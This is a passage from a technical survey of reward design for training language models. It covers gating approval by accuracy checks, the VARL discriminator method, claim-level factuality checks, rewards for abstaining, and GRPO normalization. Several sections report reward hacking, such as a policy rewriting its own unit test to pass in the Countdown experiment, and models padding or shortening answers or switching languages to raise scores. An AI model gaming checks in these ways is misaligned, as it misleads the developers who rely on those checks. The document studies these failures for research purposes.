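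Later designs have tried to keep small score differences from spreading across a group's full reward range. Wu and colleagues standardize the judge's scores within each group of passed or failed attempts and ignore those within half a standard deviation of the mean, a range they call a deadzone. A smooth curve then reduces the influence of scores just outside it. Average accuracy was 32.0% without either step, 32.6% with the deadzone alone and 33.2% with both.

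The deadzone removes attempts near the middle of their group, but it can leave trivial differences in place. If a group has only two attempts and they are nearly tied, each is still about 0.71 standard deviations from their mean, which is outside the deadzone. The last step of the method then stretches them to the full −0.15 and 0.15. A slight preference between two failed attempts therefore counts as much as a strong one.

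*GTS* (2026), which concerns sampling a model's hidden reasoning, gives correct answers a base reward of r₀ and incorrect ones −r₀. It then adds a smaller term, α·tanh(z), where z is an answer's standardized score among the correct or incorrect answers. The tanh keeps this term between −α and α, so the rewards for correct and incorrect answers don't overlap if α is no larger than r₀. The method adds the term only in groups of at least three, which avoids the problem with pairs. But three answers with nearly tied scores would still get rewards spread across most of their group's range, because standardizing removes how far apart the scores were.

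A developer can also use only the order of the scores and ignore their size. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, then shorter correct answers above longer ones. The reward model's preference decides only between correct answers of similar length. This makes the order of priorities explicit, but a lead of 0.01 in the reward model's score can still move an answer up a full rank.

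## Multiplying correctness by likeness to human work: VARL

VARL (Verifier-Gated Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), a method from July 2026, multiplies the result of an accuracy check by a score for how closely an answer resembles human work. Unlike a banded reward, VARL doesn't limit how much the second score can change a correct answer's reward, so a correct answer that looks nothing like human work gets almost no reward.

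### Learning to recognize human answers

The second score comes from a discriminator, a model that learns to tell human answers from the policy's. It gives each answer a probability D, between 0 and 1, that a person wrote it. With a for the result of the accuracy check, 1 or 0, the reward is:

r = a·D

The policy and the discriminator train side by side. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from their rewards with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards. The discriminator trains on human answers and on policy answers that passed the check. Wrong answers are left out because they would teach it to spot mistakes, which the check already does. Half of the policy answers it trains on are recent and half come from the whole run, so that it doesn't forget tricks the policy used earlier. The discriminator skips updates when it is at least 80%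 accurate, which keeps it from getting too far ahead of the policy.

Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are small edits and 10% are complete rewrites, while the policy's accepted fixes are 30% small edits and 70% rewrites. If h is the human share of a type of answer and m is the policy's share, an ideal discriminator gives:

D = h / (h + m)

A small edit scores 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75 and a rewrite scores 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, so the policy learns to make more small edits. Once its mix matches the human one, both types score 0.5. If it makes only small edits, small edits score 0.47 and a rare rewrite would score close to 1. The reward is therefore higher for whatever the policy does less often than people do, which moves the policy toward the human mix and away from any single style.

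### How this differs from approval

The discriminator's score resembles an approval score because it covers qualities that an accuracy check misses, such as style. The discriminator is also trained like a reward model, except that the human answer is always the preferred one.

The score depends on what people wrote, not on ratings of the policy's answers. What people write can differ from what they like to read. A flattering answer may please a rater and still score badly if the human examples contain no flattery, and so may an answer that is clearer than any of the examples.

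The score also keeps changing during training. An ordinary reward model has the same flaws throughout, so a policy that finds one can exploit it until the run ends. In VARL, the discriminator can learn to recognize a trick once it becomes common. However, the changing score can make training unstable. VARL's developers say they reduced this problem through engineering but didn't eliminate it.

The developer also has to choose the discriminator's input. In an experiment with stories, it received short descriptions of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When it received the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between long and short, and the reward from the check was lower.

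### Pass rate times style

VARL's developers show that the average reward splits into two factors:

average reward = α·S

Here α is the pass rate, the share of answers that the check accepts, and S is a style term, the average of D. The first step of their proof is correct, since wrong answers earn zero and only correct ones contribute. But the proof then averages D over all of the policy's answers, when it should average over only the correct ones.

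The mistake is harmless if style and correctness are unrelated. It matters when one kind of answer is correct more often, as in this extension of the bug-fixing example:

| Type of fix | Share of all answers | Share of these that pass | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | 50% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Rewrite | 50% | 70% | 0.125 |

Half of the answers pass. Among those, 30% are small edits and 70% are rewrites, so S is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.31, and the average reward is 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.16. Averaging D over all answers instead gives 0.44 and a predicted reward of 0.22, which is 40% too high.

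The correction doesn't require changing the method, since the discriminator already trains only on accepted answers. But it narrows what the method achieves, because the reward makes the policy's correct answers resemble human ones without affecting the style of its wrong answers.

With an ideal discriminator, the corrected style term has an exact meaning:

S = 1/2 − Δ/4

Δ is the sum of (h − m)² / (h + m) over all types of answer. It measures the distance between the human mix and the policy's, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they have nothing in common. In the example, Δ is 0.75. The style term can't exceed 0.5, so even a policy that is always correct and perfectly human-like has an average reward of 0.5.

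Because the factors multiply, a better style can make up for a lower pass rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tradeoff. Fast programs earned extra reward only if they were correct, and accuracy fell from 46.9% to about 43%.

### Why the second score must not be negative

If S were negative, a higher pass rate would lower the average reward, and the policy would learn to fail. S can be negative if a designer replaces D with a reward model's raw score.

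In the earlier example, a correct answer with a raw score of −1.5 earned less than a wrong answer, which got 0. If that correct answer is the only one in a group of four, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about −1.73 and each wrong answer about 0.58, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that a negative raw score doesn't mean the answer is bad, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 2 to every raw score for the prompt turns −1.5 into 0.5, and the correct answer then scores higher than the wrong ones.

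Applying the sigmoid function to the score, as the Qwen2.5-Math reward does, keeps the reward for a correct answer above the 0 given to a wrong one. A score of −1.5, for example, becomes 0.18. Taking the logarithm afterward would make the reward negative again, because the logarithm of any number between 0 and 1 is negative. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of a sigmoid, but they add their scores together instead of multiplying them by a check.

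VARL's developers compared four ways to turn the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. One was the log-odds, ln(D / (1 − D)), which is negative whenever D is below 0.5. In the bug-fixing example, the accepted answers have an average log-odds of −1.03. The average reward would be −0.52 at a pass rate of 50%, and would fall to −0.83 if the pass rate rose to 80% with the same mix of fixes. Two other options are never negative but have no upper limit, so a few answers could dominate training. The fourth option, D itself, is the only one that is both bounded and never negative.

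Researchers who trained agents to imitate experts had encountered the same problem years earlier. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that agents whose discriminator gave mostly negative rewards early in training often ended the task early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

### Three experiments

The experiments compared VARL with three simpler methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the example answers. The second uses the accuracy check alone as the reward, and the third uses the discriminator alone.

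In the first experiment, the policy learned to repair faulty Python programs from coding contests. It trained on 22,000 programs, each with a human fix, and unit tests checked its repairs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the unit tests alone, but it led to small edits, while the model trained only on the tests tended to rewrite whole programs.

One test program used the wrong symbol for powers and stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing. The fine-tuned model fixed only the first bug. The check-only model wrote a new program, which was also wrong. The VARL model fixed both bugs and left the rest unchanged.

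The second experiment used 25,000 Reddit writing prompts paired with human-written stories. The "check" was a Gemini model that decided which of two stories was better, so this experiment combined a form of approval with human likeness and provides little evidence about accuracy. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the results. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, slightly less than training on the Gemini judge alone did.

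The judge-only model's small lead came with a narrower style. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones.

The third experiment used a check that the policy could cheat. In the game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 29 and 54 can reach 56 with 54 / 2 + 29. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a programming task with two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. The policy returns both files, so it can pass by rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate, untouched test measures true accuracy.

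The example answers came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, not from people, and 10% of them involved cheating. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of only two models that learned to cheat when Khalifa and colleagues trained eight on the game without any examples to imitate.

VARL raised the model's true accuracy from 20% to 60%, almost matching a model trained on the untouched test, and the model cheated in 1% of its answers. Fine-tuning alone and the discriminator alone led to little cheating but didn't improve accuracy much.

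Fine-tuned models that then trained on the flawed check cheated in more than 96% of their answers. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent this at either strength the researchers tried. The penalty compares the models one piece of text at a time, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the text of an honest one.

Early in VARL's training, cheating rose at around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero. The researchers attribute the fall to cheating becoming common enough for the discriminator to recognize it as the policy's work.

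The examples probably helped, since 90% of them were honest. But an ideal discriminator would only pull the policy's accepted answers toward the examples' mix, which includes 10% cheating. Once cheating fell below that share, the formula for D would give a cheating answer a higher score than an honest one. The measured rate was 1%, so something else must have kept cheating that low. Perhaps the discriminator could still tell the policy's cheating answers from o4-mini's.

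### The product against the sum

VARL's developers also trained models with the sum a + D instead of the product a·D. The choice made little difference in bug fixing. They suggest this is because the discriminator's score changes gradually as edits get closer to the original program, so even the sum encourages small fixes. In Countdown, the product did much better because the sum still rewarded cheating.

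The Countdown result doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the product is a stronger way to put correctness first than the sum. D is always below 1, so the sum already ranks every accepted answer above every rejected one, as the Qwen2.5-Math reward does. This ranking was the problem, because the check was accepting cheating answers.

The table compares two strategies using invented scores. Cheating always passes, but the discriminator detects it. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time and look like the examples whether or not they pass. The bands are the earlier ones, 0.6a + 0.4D.

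| Strategy | Pass rate | D | Product | Sum | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Honest attempts | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

With these scores, the product gives honest attempts the higher average reward once they succeed more than about 8% of the time. The sum does so only when they succeed more than 45% of the time, which is hard for a policy that starts at 20%.

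### Mutual veto

Multiplying the two scores worked in Countdown because a low score on either one made the product low, not because accuracy was ranked first. The check gave zero to answers that looked right but failed, and the discriminator gave almost zero to answers that passed the check by cheating.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) notes that when scores are added, several slightly positive ones can hide one that is dangerously low. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The two answers tie at about 4.39 when their raw reward-model scores are added, but multiplying the probabilities gives the balanced answer 0.81 and the other 0.45.

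A veto is useful when the check has false positives, as it did in Countdown. When the check is reliable, the veto can only take reward away from correct answers. For example, a correct proof that uses an approach no person has tried could get almost no reward because it is unlike the examples.

Designers can limit the veto. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the steps of a model's reasoning, multiplies several penalties but keeps each one above zero, so no single fault can wipe out the reward. With a maximum penalty of 50%, for instance, a solution whose steps all have one fault keeps half its reward. In Countdown, however, a guaranteed minimum would also reward accepted answers that cheat. The choice depends on whether the designer trusts the check or the second score more.

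### Other tests of multiplying

In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images. They scored whether the answer was correct, how sound the reasoning was, and whether the model had chosen correctly between reasoning first and answering directly. They then compared the product of the three scores with their average.

| Benchmark | Average of the scores | Product |
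|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 46.1% | 49.4% |
| LogicVista | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| MMMU | 63.8% | 66.1% |

The product did better than the average on all three, but the average was a weak baseline. It gave correctness only a third of the weight, so a wrong answer with perfect scores for the other two qualities received twice the reward of a correct answer that failed both. The comparison shows the danger of giving correctness too little weight, but a sum that weighted correctness more heavily might have done as well as the product.

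Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller difference in a fairer comparison. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, they trained a Llama model to write answers that were both good and different from one another, and put the quality and diversity scores on the same scale before adding them. After a correction for answer length, the version trained on the product of the scores won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the version trained on the sum won 53.2%. On two other sets of prompts, the version trained on the sum was slightly ahead, within the margin of error.

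The same researchers also multiplied a correctness check on math answers by a score for how much each answer differed from the others in its group. They measured difference either by using a model to classify whether two solutions were essentially the same or by counting four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. The table shows average accuracy on four math competitions for Qwen3-4B-Base.

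| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check alone | 23.4% |
| Check × difference in meaning | 26.9% |
| Check × difference in wording | 22.5% |

Rewarding different solutions made the model more accurate, probably because it explored more approaches during training. Rewarding different wording made it slightly less accurate, and the model learned to raise that score by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Both scores were multiplied by correctness, so wrong answers earned nothing, but the model still exploited the wording score in answers that passed the accuracy check.

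## Factual answers with many claims, and answers that admit ignorance

A biography can contain dozens of factual claims that no answer key fully covers, whereas a math problem has one final result to check. To put accuracy first in open-ended text, a developer has to decide how many false claims an answer may contain before approval stops counting, and how much reward an honest "I don't know" should get.

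### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most automatic checks of open text have three steps. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes them for VeriScore, a widely used tool. First, a language model splits the answer into separate claims. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two claims. The tool then searches the web for evidence on each claim. Finally, a model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

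VeriScore counts the claims in an answer (T) and the claims that the evidence supports (S). The answer's precision is S/T. Precision doesn't measure how much the answer covers, so VeriScore also calculates min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of true claims expected from an answer of that kind. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. With K = 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75 on both measures and overall. An answer with only four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but an F1 of 0.33.

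The original tool takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running many of its steps in parallel.

The check measures agreement with the evidence it finds, so a true claim fails if the search turns up nothing relevant. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points.

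### Why a strict gate favors short answers

A strict gate counts approval only if the answer contains no false claims. A graded check uses the share of claims that are supported.

Suppose each claim in an answer is true with probability q, independently of the others. An answer with n claims then passes a strict gate with probability qⁿ. The table uses q = 0.97.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of passing a strict gate | Expected share of true claims |
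|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 74% | 97% |
| 20 | 54% | 97% |
| 40 | 30% | 97% |

If the reward for a passing answer is its approval score, the 40-claim answer needs about 2.5 times the approval of the 10-claim answer to earn the same average reward. Adding a claim that is true with probability q raises the average reward only if it multiplies approval by more than 1/q. Approval must therefore rise by more than about 3% for a claim that is 97% likely to be true, and by more than about 67% for one that is 60% likely. The gate rewards the policy for dropping doubtful claims, but also for dropping fairly certain ones that readers value only a little.

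Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once. This clustering lets long answers pass more often than the formula predicts, but each additional claim still adds a chance to fail.

The check's own mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and these errors are independent, it will fail 55% of answers that contain 40 claims, all of them true.

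Under a graded check, length doesn't affect expected precision if every claim is equally likely to be true. But a model is usually more accurate on some claims than on others. Suppose ten of its claims are each 99% likely to be true and another thirty are each 90% likely. Including all forty gives an expected precision of 92%, and including only the first ten gives 99%. Precision therefore also favors the shorter answer, but much less than a strict gate does. Under a strict gate, leaving out the thirty less certain claims raises the chance of passing from 4% to 90%.

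A policy can also raise its precision by padding an answer with trivial true statements. If two of ten claims are false, the error rate is 20%, and adding ten such statements cuts it to 10%. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, identifies both padding and shortening as ways to exploit such a score. To discourage padding, the model's developers group claims that mean the same thing and give more weight to those central to the answer.

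### Binary RAR: a strict check without approval

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict check and leaves approval out of the reward. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR, is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A claim passes if the documents neither support nor contradict it, which limits the harm from failed searches. The checking model reads the whole answer at once, which is two to four times faster than checking each claim separately.

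The table compares several rewards for Qwen3-8B. The AlpacaEval win rate is a rough measure of approval.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

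Training on the judge's rating alone made long answers slightly less accurate. The VeriScore reward made them more accurate, but the model drifted toward vague, safe statements and its win rate fell. Binary RAR reduced errors further with almost no loss in win rate.

The answers did get shorter, mostly because the model dropped false claims. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

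This result depended on a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers to avoid errors. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which may have helped preserve the win rate.

Luo and colleagues later trained models with the same two factuality rewards and got mixed results. On five benchmarks, the average F1 of Qwen3-8B barely changed, from 65.6% to 65.8% with Binary RAR and 65.2% with VeriScore. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5% to about 68% with either reward. Even though F1 also measures coverage, Qwen3-8B's score should have risen clearly if the model had kept its correct claims and dropped most of its false ones, as in the original study.

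### Adding precision, detail and a judge's preference

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a graded check and added approval to it:

R = S/(T + 1) + λ·ln(1 + S) + μ·w

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

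The researchers set μ to 0.1, so winning the judge's preference adds as much reward as about ten points of precision. An answer with 85% of its claims supported can therefore outscore one with 92%. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A win rate above 50% means that a separate judge, GPT-4o, usually preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

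| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision + preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed here. The extra 1 in the formula may have helped a little, because ten supported claims out of ten earn 0.91 and forty out of forty earn 0.98.

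An accuracy check can't catch irrelevant answers, because every claim in them may be true. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The preference term in the reward counteracts such answers but lowers precision slightly, by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone.

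Amatya and colleagues trained five copies of the same Llama model, one with this reward and four with other factuality methods. Almost none improved significantly on the original. However, the test of this reward was weak because it used only a tenth of the published training.

They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. But these claims were about as common with the other methods that produced long answers, so the reward may not have caused the filler, though it failed to discourage it.

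### Strict checks combined with a checklist

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the length effect more directly by changing only the reward. Its strict check gives G = 1 if every factual sentence in an answer has support, and 0 otherwise. Language models wrote a checklist of key points for each question, which was used to measure what the answer leaves out. The coverage score C runs from 0 to 1. Required points account for the first 0.8, and optional points count only after the answer covers all the required ones.

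Their preferred reward adds these scores to a judge's preference w, which is 1 if the answer beats one from the starting model:

R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1w

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, strict check | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
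| Qwen3-4B, checklist | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek 8B, before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, strict check | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, checklist | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

With the strict check alone, both models made fewer claims and covered less of what the question required. The DeepSeek model, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, cut its number of claims by more than half. Its answers shrank so quickly in early runs that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

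Wang and colleagues' combined reward works like a banded reward, though they call it soft, in contrast to a gate. A fully supported answer earns at least 0.5 and any other answer earns at most 0.5, so approval and coverage cannot lift an answer with an unsupported claim above a fully supported one.

Even so, the combined reward produced far fewer fully supported answers than the strict check did, probably because most long answers contain at least one unsupported sentence. When every answer in a group fails, the reward ranks them only by coverage and preference, so an answer with ten false claims can beat an answer with just one. A graded check would still distinguish between them.

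### Making other qualities depend on factuality

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* comes closer to counting approval only when an answer is factual, using the graded multiplier described earlier. Its model writes search answers for RedNote, a Chinese social platform.

The multiplier, B, averages the scores for basic requirements such as factual grounding, with a small constant δ added to each score s:

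B = the geometric mean of (s + δ) / (1 + δ)

The constant δ prevents numerical problems when a score is zero, but it also weakens the gate. Suppose an answer perfectly meets two of three basic requirements but scores zero on the third, grounding. With δ = 0.1, B is 0.45, so the answer keeps almost half of its reward. With δ = 0.01, it keeps 21%.

In a live test against the existing system, the rate of repeat searches fell by 2.81%, and a measure of how often users properly read the answers rose by 1.03%. These figures reflect user behavior, not whether the answers were accurate, and they don't isolate the effect of making approval depend on the accuracy check.

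*Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a model to correct or retract its own false claims. The paper also uses a product as the reward, multiplying scores for legibility and staying on topic by a score from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The method reduced false claims by 58%, but that figure includes choosing the best of 32 attempts, so not all of the reduction came from training.

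*Baichuan-M3* reverses the priority by penalizing false claims only when the task score is high. The reward is the task score minus this penalty, which has almost no effect at a task score of 0.75 and almost full effect at 0.95. The developers want the model to learn medical reasoning before they penalize its errors, so that it doesn't become too cautious.

However, the formula can give a lower reward to an answer that has both a higher task score and less false content. An answer with a task score of 0.75 and false claims making up 60% of its weighted content gets a reward of about 0.75, while one with a task score of 0.95 and 30% false content gets 0.65.

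### Agentic Reward Modeling: a plain sum

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, simply added correctness scores to an ordinary reward model's score. A language model first decides which checks a prompt needs. One check covers factual accuracy, and another covers explicit instructions such as a word limit. Every score has a weight of 1:

R = reward-model score + factuality score + instruction score

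To save time, the factuality check examines only the facts on which two answers differ. It looks for evidence on those facts, either through a search engine or in the model's own knowledge, then scores each answer from 0 to 1. The check can therefore add at most 1 point to an answer's lead, and a gap of more than 1 point in the reward-model score would outweigh it.

The sum still picked better answers than the reward model alone. On hard pairs from RM-Bench, where style can mislead a reward model, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2% with GPT-4o mini running the checks. Using a search engine instead of the model's own knowledge lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material.

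Peng and colleagues also used the scores to train a model. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

| Scores used to choose answers | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.8% | 39.5% |
| Reward model alone | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Reward model + checks | 55.3% | 48.5% |

Training on the reward model alone made the model worse at trivia questions, and adding the checks' scores to the reward more than reversed the decline. Peng and colleagues didn't compare this sum with a gate, which would count approval only after the checks pass, so the results show that an accuracy check helps but not whether adding is the best way to use it.

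### When "I don't know" earns nothing

Most gates give 0 to a wrong answer. If "I don't know" also gets 0, a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance. Suppose a guess has a 20% chance of being right and would earn an approval score of 0.8 if it passed. Its average reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the policy does better by guessing.

Binary RAR has the opposite incentive because "I don't know" contains no false claim and so receives a reward of 1. Even an answer that is 95% likely to be correct receives only 0.95 on average, so the reward alone would favor never answering.

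The trained model didn't go that far, probably because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It declined 55.2% of questions on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had learned to withhold doubtful answers without losing knowledge.

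In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the three cases by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The guess with a 20% chance of being right now has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%.

The researchers compared this with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering factual questions from the CRAG dataset with retrieved documents.

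| Reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward halved the share of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Across four question sets, it lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong.

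Neither version includes approval. A developer who wants only to maximize the number of correct answers would choose the two-valued reward, so the meaning of putting accuracy first depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

### How much abstaining should earn

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns u, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + u)/2. Wei and colleagues tested three values of u on CRAG.

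| Reward for abstaining | Chance needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model became more cautious as u, the reward for abstaining, rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that u = 0 works best because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score gives each outcome the same value as the training reward does when u = 0. If each abstention added half a point, the model trained with u = 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right value of u depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

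A high reward for abstaining can also make training fragile. Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL, which gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 67%. The model ended up refusing in every run that used the learning rate in the published code or skipped an initial round of fine-tuning. In a run that used a different learning rate and included the initial fine-tuning, the model refused only 0.2% of the time near the end of training, so the reward was not the sole cause.

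Combining approval with a reward for abstaining also gives the policy an incentive to guess more freely when it can write an answer people will like. Suppose a correct answer earns its approval score p, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.4. The policy should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 0.4/p. This threshold is 80% for an answer with an approval score of 0.5, but 40% for one with a score of 1. Restricting the reward for correct answers to between 0.6 and 1 narrows the range of thresholds to between 40% and 67%.

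In a long answer, the model can abstain on a single point by leaving it out. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards each true claim with 1 − ε and subtracts ε for each false one, where ε is a small positive number. A claim with probability q of being true adds q − ε to the reward on average, so the model gains by including it whenever q exceeds ε. This removes the incentive to give short answers, but a small ε encourages guesses. With ε = 0.1, even a claim that is 20% likely to be true raises the expected reward.

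A developer can also put the priorities into a reward model's training data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions that a model answers from supplied documents. If the documents don't contain the answer, the method ranks abstaining above any attempt to answer. If they do, it ranks an attempt above abstaining, then compares attempts on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, in that order, until it finds a difference. The training pairs follow this lexical priority, but the reward model has to learn it from 1,220 examples, so its scores may not follow the order for new answers.

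## What group normalization does to the priority

Before GRPO uses rewards to update the policy, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the reward ranks every right answer to a prompt above every wrong one, these steps preserve that order. But they change how strongly training acts on each answer and whether it makes the answer more or less likely, and either change can weaken the priority the reward gives to accuracy.

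### Two groups worked by hand

Under the reward a·(1 + 0.1p), a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns between 1 and 1.1, so approval looks like a minor tie-breaker. The table applies this reward to two groups of four answers.

| Group | Answer | p | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Right | 0.90 | 1.090 | 1.07 |
| Mixed | Right | 0.20 | 1.020 | 0.93 |
| Mixed | Wrong | 0.90 | 0 | −1.00 |
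| Mixed | Wrong | 0.20 | 0 | −1.00 |
| All right | Right | 0.54 | 1.054 | 1.34 |
| All right | Right | 0.52 | 1.052 | 0.45 |
| All right | Right | 0.50 | 1.050 | −0.45 |
| All right | Right | 0.48 | 1.048 | −1.34 |

In the mixed group, correctness matters much more than approval. Right and wrong answers are about 2 points apart, while the two right answers are only 0.13 apart despite a large difference in approval.

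The standard deviation in the second group is about 0.002, so dividing by it turns approval differences of a few hundredths into full-size updates. Training penalizes the last answer, which is correct, more than it penalizes the wrong answers in the mixed group.

The small weight on approval makes no difference here. Every reward in the group has the form 1 + λp. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the spread removes λ:

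Aᵢ = (pᵢ − mean(p)) / std(p)

A weight of 0.001 would give practically the same advantages as a weight of 0.1. A larger reward for correctness wouldn't help either, because every answer in the group would receive it. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves that if rewards within a mixed group differ only by correctness, an equal bonus for every correct answer leaves the advantages unchanged.

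Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as the policy improves. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group are correct 43% of the time. At 98%, this rises to 85%. For a single prompt, letting approval decide between correct answers is what a tie-breaker should do. But all prompts train the same model, so these approval updates compete at full strength with updates about correctness on other prompts.

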